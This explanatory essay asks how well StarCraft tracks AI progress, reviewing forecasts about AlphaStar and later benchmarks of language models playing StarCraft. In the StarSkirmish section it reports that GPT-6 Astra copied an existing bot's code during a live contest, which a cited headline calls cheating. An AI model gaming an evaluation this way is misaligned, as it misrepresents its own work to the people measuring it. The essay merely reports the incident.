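AI Impacts kept the StarCraft question in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that both surveys included all 32 of the original tasks, whether or not the organisers thought AI could already do them. So the inclusion of StarCraft in 2023 doesn't mean the organisers considered it unsolved. The question still required AI to play from a video of the screen and beat the best players at least 50% of the time.

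About 250 people gave estimates for each task in 2023, roughly ten times as many as answered the StarCraft question in 2016. The paper names six tasks that they expected to take more than ten years. These include wiring a new house and proving publishable theorems, but not StarCraft.

The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If researchers had seen AlphaStar's victories as a major sign of progress towards general AI, their forecasts might have moved earlier after 2019. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, the date had moved to 2047.

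*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) fits this pattern. It surveyed researchers in autumn 2019, about eight months after DeepMind announced its victory over MaNa. Respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers were analysed in the same way. The 2019 survey also used a less demanding definition of human-level AI, which should have made the date earlier. Another 49 people answered the original question in both years, and their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

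An event that happens roughly when expected shouldn't change a forecast much. Researchers surveyed in 2016 already expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players within several years, so their forecasts may have accounted for a success like AlphaStar's. Although the surveys show that AlphaStar didn't noticeably surprise the field, researchers may still have thought StarCraft was relevant to general AI.

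### Forecasts about beating a professional

Other forecasters chose an easier target than beating the best players in the world. In early 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that someone had since made a bet with him on this forecast.

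AlphaStar won its matches in December 2018, just before the deadline. DeepMind didn't announce the victories until January 2019, so anyone settling the bet on New Year's Eve from public information would have declared that AI had missed the deadline.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, had a similar question, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*. It attracted 258 forecasters, whose median date was 8 August 2019. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. Metaculus resolved the question on 24 January 2019, five days before that range began. The victory had taken place five weeks before the question was resolved, so it came somewhat earlier than the forecasters expected.

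Brundage also predicted, with 60% confidence, that one of the top three bots in the 2017 StarCraft competition would use deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks). The highest-placed bot that used it came fourth, so he counted the forecast as wrong. He noted that he could have counted it as right under a looser reading, because deep learning had made progress on smaller parts of the game.

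### Whether AI has met the 2016 test

On a loose reading of the survey question, AlphaStar met its conditions when it beat MaNa, two and a half years after the survey. The median respondent had given a 10% chance of this happening within two years and a 50% chance within five. On this reading, the researchers were slightly too cautious, though the result was well within the range they considered plausible.

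On a strict reading, AlphaStar failed the test in two ways. It received a list of units instead of a video, and it never beat the best players in a serious match, since the series against Serral was casual. AI Impacts' *Atari early* similarly described AI as close on StarCraft but the prediction as not exactly resolved as stated.

No program is known to have met the strict test since then. The median respondent who named a year had expected a 90% chance of success within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Judged by the strict test, the researchers were too optimistic.

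| Reading of the test | Has AI met it? | Verdict on the 2016 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a leading professional, with any input | Yes, in December 2018 | Slightly too cautious |
| Beat the best players, with any input | Not in a serious match | Too optimistic |
| Beat the best players from a video of the screen | No known case | Too optimistic |
| A top laboratory could do this within a year | Probably, but nobody has shown it | Unclear |

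The last reading is closest to the survey question, which defined success as feasibility. A top laboratory could probably pass the test now. The question sets no speed limit, and a speed limit was probably AlphaStar's greatest handicap against players of MaNa's level. A laboratory could also train a second network to recognise units on the screen. But the program would have to move a camera around to see the whole map, and the only version of AlphaStar that MaNa beat was one that had to use a camera. Nobody knows what year the task became feasible, so the forecast's accuracy can't be judged on this reading.

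### What one forecast can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time, and events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. A single event can't show whether a 50% forecast was well calibrated, because it treats both outcomes as equally likely. A failed 90% forecast is more informative, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be wrong on about one in ten of them.

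Levermore (2023) scored all 32 tasks, using the answers of the people who had named years. He counted a task as feasible if someone had publicly done it by February 2023, and by that standard he judged that AI had succeeded at 10 tasks. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21.

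Levermore at first counted StarCraft as a success, then changed his mind because AlphaStar hadn't beaten the very best players. This didn't change the score, because he had given StarCraft a forecast of 50%, which adds 0.25 to the total before averaging whether or not the event happens. He got the 50% by taking the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and rounding them down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about.

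StarCraft was one of seven tasks with a 50% forecast under this method. Levermore judged that AI had succeeded at three of them (grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists and answering factual questions). Counting StarCraft as a success would make the total four. Either total is close to half, but three successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 82%. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points would require around 100 forecasts at 50%. Those forecasts would also have to be fairly independent, whereas one advance, such as better language models, can complete several of these tasks at once.

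The researchers were about right on the pace of progress, but their overall score of 0.21 is only weak evidence that they could tell which tasks would come first. Someone who knew that AI would succeed at 10 of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, would also have scored 0.21 by giving each task a 31% chance.

Levermore was more positive on this point. He shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, and the score got worse, rising to 0.31. But he reports only one shuffle, and by his method the average over all shuffles would be about 0.27. His rounding also worsened the researchers' score, since it counted a forecast of 45% as 10%. The researchers probably had some idea of which tasks were easier. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

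### How effort changes the date

Progress in games may have looked slow partly because laboratories stopped working on them. DeepMind declared its StarCraft II challenge complete in 2019, when its best program was still rated slightly below TLO. The strict test may have remained unmet since then because beating the best players is very hard, or because DeepMind, the organisation most likely to do it, had moved on. The survey forecasts don't show which explanation is right.

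Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, is a clearer case. The median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best humans at new levels within four years and a 90% chance within six. Levermore judged that AI still hadn't done this in 2023, although the game looks far simpler than StarCraft. Presumably no major laboratory tried very hard. The forecast may also have affected the effort. According to *Atari early*, the website of an Angry Birds competition for AI cited the survey as pressure to do better.

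More effort can also make a milestone arrive sooner. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later, after Google had put much more money and talent into the problem than earlier Go programmers had.

The survey's definition of feasibility was meant to remove effort from the forecasts. It covered what a laboratory could do, so a lack of interest in a task shouldn't have counted against the researchers' forecasts. But we can usually confirm that a task is feasible only after someone does it. Levermore therefore required a public success, and acknowledged that he was probably undercounting what laboratories could do.

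Asking forecasters two questions would be better: how likely a top laboratory is to make a serious attempt by a certain date, and how likely that attempt is to succeed. Suppose one forecaster thinks an attempt would have a 90% chance of success but gives only a 50% chance that a top laboratory will make one. Another is sure that one will try but gives the attempt a 45% chance of success. Both would forecast a 45% chance of victory, even though they disagree sharply about how capable AI is.

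## What language models' play shows about general ability

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that beating top players at StarCraft could not show that a program was intelligent, because a developer can "buy" skill at any single game by building in knowledge of the game or adding more and more training data. Chollet worked at Google at the time, and his paper appeared six days after AlphaStar's ladder results.

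Skill at chess suggests broader ability in a person, because a good player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A program may have become good at chess some other way. In 1973, the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a program would need them too. According to Chollet, programs turned out to need none of them, and Deep Blue's victory taught researchers little about human thought.

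His example of skill that comes from large amounts of data is essentially a huge lookup table. Suppose someone recorded a good action for billions of situations in a video game. In each new situation, a program would find the most similar one on record and copy the action. With enough records it would play very well, but it could not play any other game.

Nobody could fill in a lookup table for StarCraft, because the game has far too many possible situations. AlphaStar must have generalised to some extent, since its ladder games were full of situations it had never met. Chollet accepts that neural networks can handle situations close to those in their training data, but objects that a victory doesn't measure how far beyond that data a system can go.

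François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. To measure it, he built a set of puzzles called ARC, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. AlphaStar, which needed far more practice than any professional, would do badly by this standard.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that learning efficiently is all we mean by intelligence, though he agrees it is one sign. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's ARC test may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle, which is much like his own complaint about games. These are fair criticisms of his definition and his test, but his point about StarCraft doesn't depend on either.

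*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments that measured how much training data models need to learn a particular skill. In one, the researchers trained chess models without examples of keeping the king safe, then supplied those examples at different stages of training. Models that had made more progress in the rest of their training needed less data to learn the missing skill. That progress is much narrower than general intelligence. But if something similar holds for StarCraft, the amount of StarCraft training a system needs may be a better indicator of AI progress than whether it wins.

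### Whether AlphaStar's methods were general

A defender of AlphaStar could accept Chollet's argument but reply that the training method matters more than the finished program. Chollet's own reasoning partly supports this reply. He says that when an engineer writes a program to solve a puzzle, the intelligence lies in the engineer's thinking, not in the program. By the same logic, a method that could produce strong programs for many different tasks would be more impressive than any one of those programs.

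AlphaStar's developers argued that their methods would work outside StarCraft. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) lists the main projects that followed, including Mini-AlphaStar (a simplified version), TStarBot-X, SCC, DI-star and ROA-Star. All of them play StarCraft II, but the list comes from a review of StarCraft programs, so it can't show whether anyone used the methods for something else.

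*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) built on AlphaStar's league, but it is also a method for training programs to play games. Companies train language models, general-purpose AI models that learn mainly from text and code, in a way that partly resembles AlphaStar's training. They usually start with human examples and continue with rewards, often penalizing the model for straying too far from its starting version. This resemblance doesn't show that AlphaStar influenced them, since imitation learning and reinforcement learning are both much older than AlphaStar.

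The documented uses of AlphaStar's methods are mostly in games, so the claim that these methods are general remains largely untested. Other researchers may have borrowed parts of AlphaStar without saying so.

### StarCraft II as text

Developers didn't build language models to play StarCraft, so if the models play it well, the skill may come from a more general ability.

Ma and colleagues created TextStarCraft II in 2023 so that language models could play through text. The software describes the game in six categories, such as resources, buildings and visible enemies. The model replies with commands to train a unit, build something or research an upgrade. Scripts then choose the exact locations and control the units in battle, so the model handles macro but not micro.

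The models of 2023 were too slow to make a decision at every moment of the game, so the researchers condensed several moments into one summary. The model reviewed the situation, guessed the enemy's strategy and produced a list of commands, which the software carried out one at a time.

The language models played as Protoss against the built-in Zerg opponent at its fifth level of ten, called "Harder". OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo won 11. Google's Gemini Pro won five, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 won three.

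GPT-3.5 won no games at the fifth level with a simple prompt, but it won half when the prompt led it through the stages of an experienced player's thinking. Even with that prompt, it won only 8% of games at the sixth level. In Chollet's terms, much of its skill at the fifth level came from prior knowledge that people had supplied.

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen 1.8B, on records of GPT-3.5's games. In ten games against each of four people, it lost all ten to a professional and to a Grandmaster, won five against a Gold league player, and won all ten against a novice. Ma and colleagues concluded that it was about as good as a Gold player, though five wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

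The small models trained this way mostly relied on building large numbers of Stalkers. A model could apparently compete with a Gold player using little more than one copied strategy and scripts that handled the fighting.

In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a more complete text interface, with all three races and direct control of units. They trained a small model further on its own winning games, which raised its win rate against the "Harder" opponent from 55% to 72%. That is about the same as the 73% that DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, achieved without this extra training.

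Some of that improvement may have had little to do with strategy. The share of the small model's decisions that were commands the game could carry out rose from 48% before the extra training to 86% afterwards.

### What thinking costs in real time

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had recent language models play whole games of Brood War against each other. The models played through agents, programs that let a model take actions on a computer, and the game did not pause for them. There were 171 matches, and the leading systems each played 18, which is consistent with 19 systems each playing every other system once.

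OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 18 wins and no losses. Yet Swerdlow judged that none of the systems played above beginner level. He thought a human beginner could have beaten all of them with a simple rush that used Photon Cannons, a defensive building, to attack. The 171 matches were all between agents, so they can't confirm this.

The ten highest-ranked systems averaged between 8 and 26 actions per minute, while AlphaStar averaged 200 or more on the ladder. Even the unbeaten version of Astra gave only about one command every five seconds.

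A model that thinks for 40 seconds misses 960 frames of Brood War, so its decision may be out of date before it acts. Some agents exploited this delay by sending a single worker to attack the enemy's base. The opponent often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime.

The most extreme case was xAI's Grok 4.6. In one 43-minute game, it sent only six batches of commands and never produced a combat unit.

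But more thinking didn't always lead to worse play. Swerdlow tested some models at several effort levels, which control how much they think before acting.

| Model | Effort | Actions per minute | Wins in 18 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 25.7 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 17.2 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Very high | 12.6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 18.1 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 10.1 | 13 |
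| GPT-5.6 Sol | Very high | 8.0 | 11 |

Astra won more games when it thought more, even though it acted half as often. More thinking made little difference for Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Both patterns could be chance because the samples are small. But according to Swerdlow, the newer models seemed to account better for the time that thinking takes, whereas older ones tended to play as if the game were turn-based.

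The agents also made strategic mistakes. OpenAI's agents often put separate assistants in charge of the economy, production and the army. These assistants hardly communicated, so the one commanding the army sent each new soldier straight into battle while the others planned a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct the agents, they were much better at gathering an army before attacking.

### How much of the problem is speed

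Researchers can measure the effect of speed by pausing the game while the model thinks. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) does this with Beyond All Reason, an RTS game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. Much of the unit control is also automatic, and in full games the model makes a new plan about once a minute.

The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, won all its one-against-one games at the lowest of three difficulty levels but only 30% at the highest. People who used the same interface won ten out of ten games at every level. With four players all fighting each other, Gemini won 20% at the lowest level and none at the highest, while people won 100% and 70%, and slow thinking can't explain the gaps in either format.

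The results are weaker evidence of how good the latest models are. Kim, Ahn and colleagues tested several smaller, cheaper models but not GPT-6 Astra. Performance also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game, so a poor score can result from a poor harness. At the lowest level, the same Gemini model won 17% of its duels with a harness adapted from TextStarCraft II and 100% with the researchers' own.

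Another approach is to let the game run and divide the work between two models. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in StarCraft II. GPT-6 Astra makes a plan roughly once a minute, and a much faster model, JEV, picks the individual actions, typically in 0.4 seconds. Neither model had any extra training for the game.

On its own, JEV failed to beat even the second-easiest built-in opponent within 20 minutes. It never built a second base, apparently because the software offered it only things it could already afford. To save up for a base, it would have had to keep turning down cheaper purchases. With Astra's plan, the software could set minerals aside until there were enough for a base.

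The combined system won all four of its games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the elite bot. It then lost to an opponent with an unfair view of the map. Winning both games against the elite bot is compatible with a true win rate as low as 16%. The interface also improved between the two versions, so Astra's planning may not fully explain the results.

In these full games, code handled the details of carrying out the models' orders. In a separate set of 105 small battles, the models had to control every unit themselves and won only 7. By contrast, AlphaStar's early imitation network, which also controlled its own units, won most of its games against the elite bot.

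### Writing a bot in an hour

A language model can also avoid the time pressure by writing a bot in advance. In LLM Skirmish (2026), an earlier test, models wrote code to play an RTS game. The test was motivated by the fact that the best models could write whole programs in one attempt, yet struggled to get through an early cave in Pokémon Red.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) applies this approach to Brood War. Each model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. The model starts with a bot that only gathers minerals, the code of three simple demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a tool for analysing maps. It can play practice games and read reports on them, but has no internet access. When the hour ends, the bot plays on its own, as fast as the computer allows.

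Nine models each wrote five bots. Each bot played three demonstration bots and ten human-written ones, with six games against each opponent on each of three maps. That made 234 games per bot and 1,170 per model, all Protoss against Protoss. If a game lasts an hour, the side that has destroyed more wins. A model's score is the average win rate of its bots.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were practically tied, with scores between 37 and 39. But Astra won only about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

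The number of practice games a model played against strong bots predicted its score better than anything else McPheeters looked at. Astra, Sol and Gemini started playing these bots early, while their own bots were still losing to them. Other models rarely or never did. Claude Fable scored 37 despite practising almost entirely against weaker opponents. With nine models, it is hard to tell whether the practice caused the better scores or better models were more likely to practise this way.

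The conditions were easier than those of ordinary bot tournaments. Each map had only two starting positions, so a bot always knew where its opponent's base was, and it never had to face Terran or Zerg. But developers have spent years improving the best bots, and an hour is very little time.

In StarSkirmish: Hillclimb, a separate live contest, Astra copied code from Stardust, and McPheeters removed it (Bauer, *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*). A few hours later, Astra's own bot could beat bots in the highest category (Spider's Web, *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego*, 2026). This suggests that the one-hour limit holds the models back, although having seen Stardust's code may have helped Astra.

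No humans took part in StarSkirmish, so it doesn't show how Astra's bots would do against people. It is also weak evidence of how well Astra itself can play Brood War, because the model makes no decisions once a game begins. Writing a good bot requires programming skill, some knowledge of the game and sensible use of practice.

### How the scores compare with other tests

McPheeters compared nine language models' StarSkirmish scores with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited measure of general capability, and found a correlation of only 0.26. Astra ranked first on StarSkirmish but tied for fourth on the index. If StarCraft were a good indicator of general ability, the correlation should be higher.

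The figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. For nine models, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/120. A correlation of 0.26 means that the squared differences add up to about 89, compared with an average of 120 for unrelated rankings.

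With only nine models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The models are also all recent, which makes a low correlation more likely. If nine older models were added that ranked below all the current ones on both tests, the correlation across all 18 would be about 0.82, even if the two rankings of the older models agreed no better than those of the current nine. The index and StarSkirmish could therefore show similar progress over several years yet rank different current models first.

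The scores fit two programming tests, Vals IOI and WeirdML, more closely, which isn't surprising because StarSkirmish is itself a programming test. Vals IOI consists of competition problems that models also solve in C++. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks and had results for only seven of the nine models.

The StarSkirmish ranking fits less well with Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of practical computer work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full rank near the top of Terminal-Bench but near the bottom of StarSkirmish. McPheeters suggests that companies may tune their models for the best-known tests, so that those scores no longer reflect wider ability. A simpler explanation for Muse's low StarSkirmish rank may be that it was one of the models that rarely or never practised against strong bots.

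Three weeks earlier, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) had reported strong correlations with four programming tests, including Terminal-Bench. But McPheeters changed the harness, the amount of thinking, the scoring and some of the models between the two versions. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied in the first version, but Astra was clearly ahead in the second. If changes like these can alter the ranking, they may also explain why the correlations fell.

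### Skill without generality, and the reverse

AlphaStar could beat professionals at StarCraft II but couldn't do anything else. GPT-6 Astra ranks among the better models on a general index, can write a working bot in an hour, and can plan well enough to help beat the elite bot, but it plays Brood War like a beginner. So a system can have either strong StarCraft skills or fairly general ability without having the other.

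Astra's poor play doesn't show that it couldn't learn to play well. Nobody is known to have trained it for StarCraft the way DeepMind trained AlphaStar, and in the tests where it played directly, it thought slowly for such a fast game. A low score may reflect a lack of practice, a slow connection to the game or poor strategy, and most of these tests can't show which.

The language models also had some prior knowledge of StarCraft. In 2023, Ma and colleagues asked several of them about build orders and strategies, and Grandmaster players rated GPT-4's answers highest. The models' training text presumably includes strategy guides and perhaps the code of public bots. Chollet's argument therefore applies to them too, because we can't tell how efficiently a model learned to play without knowing how much it had already learned about the game.

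The change over time may be more informative than any single score. In 2023, GPT-3.5 won 8% of its games against the sixth level of the built-in opponent. In 2026, Astra and JEV won both their games at the seventh level. None of these models was trained for the game. The two systems used different interfaces and versions of StarCraft II, and two games is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with general progress making StarCraft skill easier to acquire.

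That comparison will work only as long as developers don't train their models for the tests. McPheeters has partnered with Good Start Labs to offer StarSkirmish as an environment for reinforcement learning. A developer could use it to train a model to write better Brood War bots, and a higher score might then reflect only that training.
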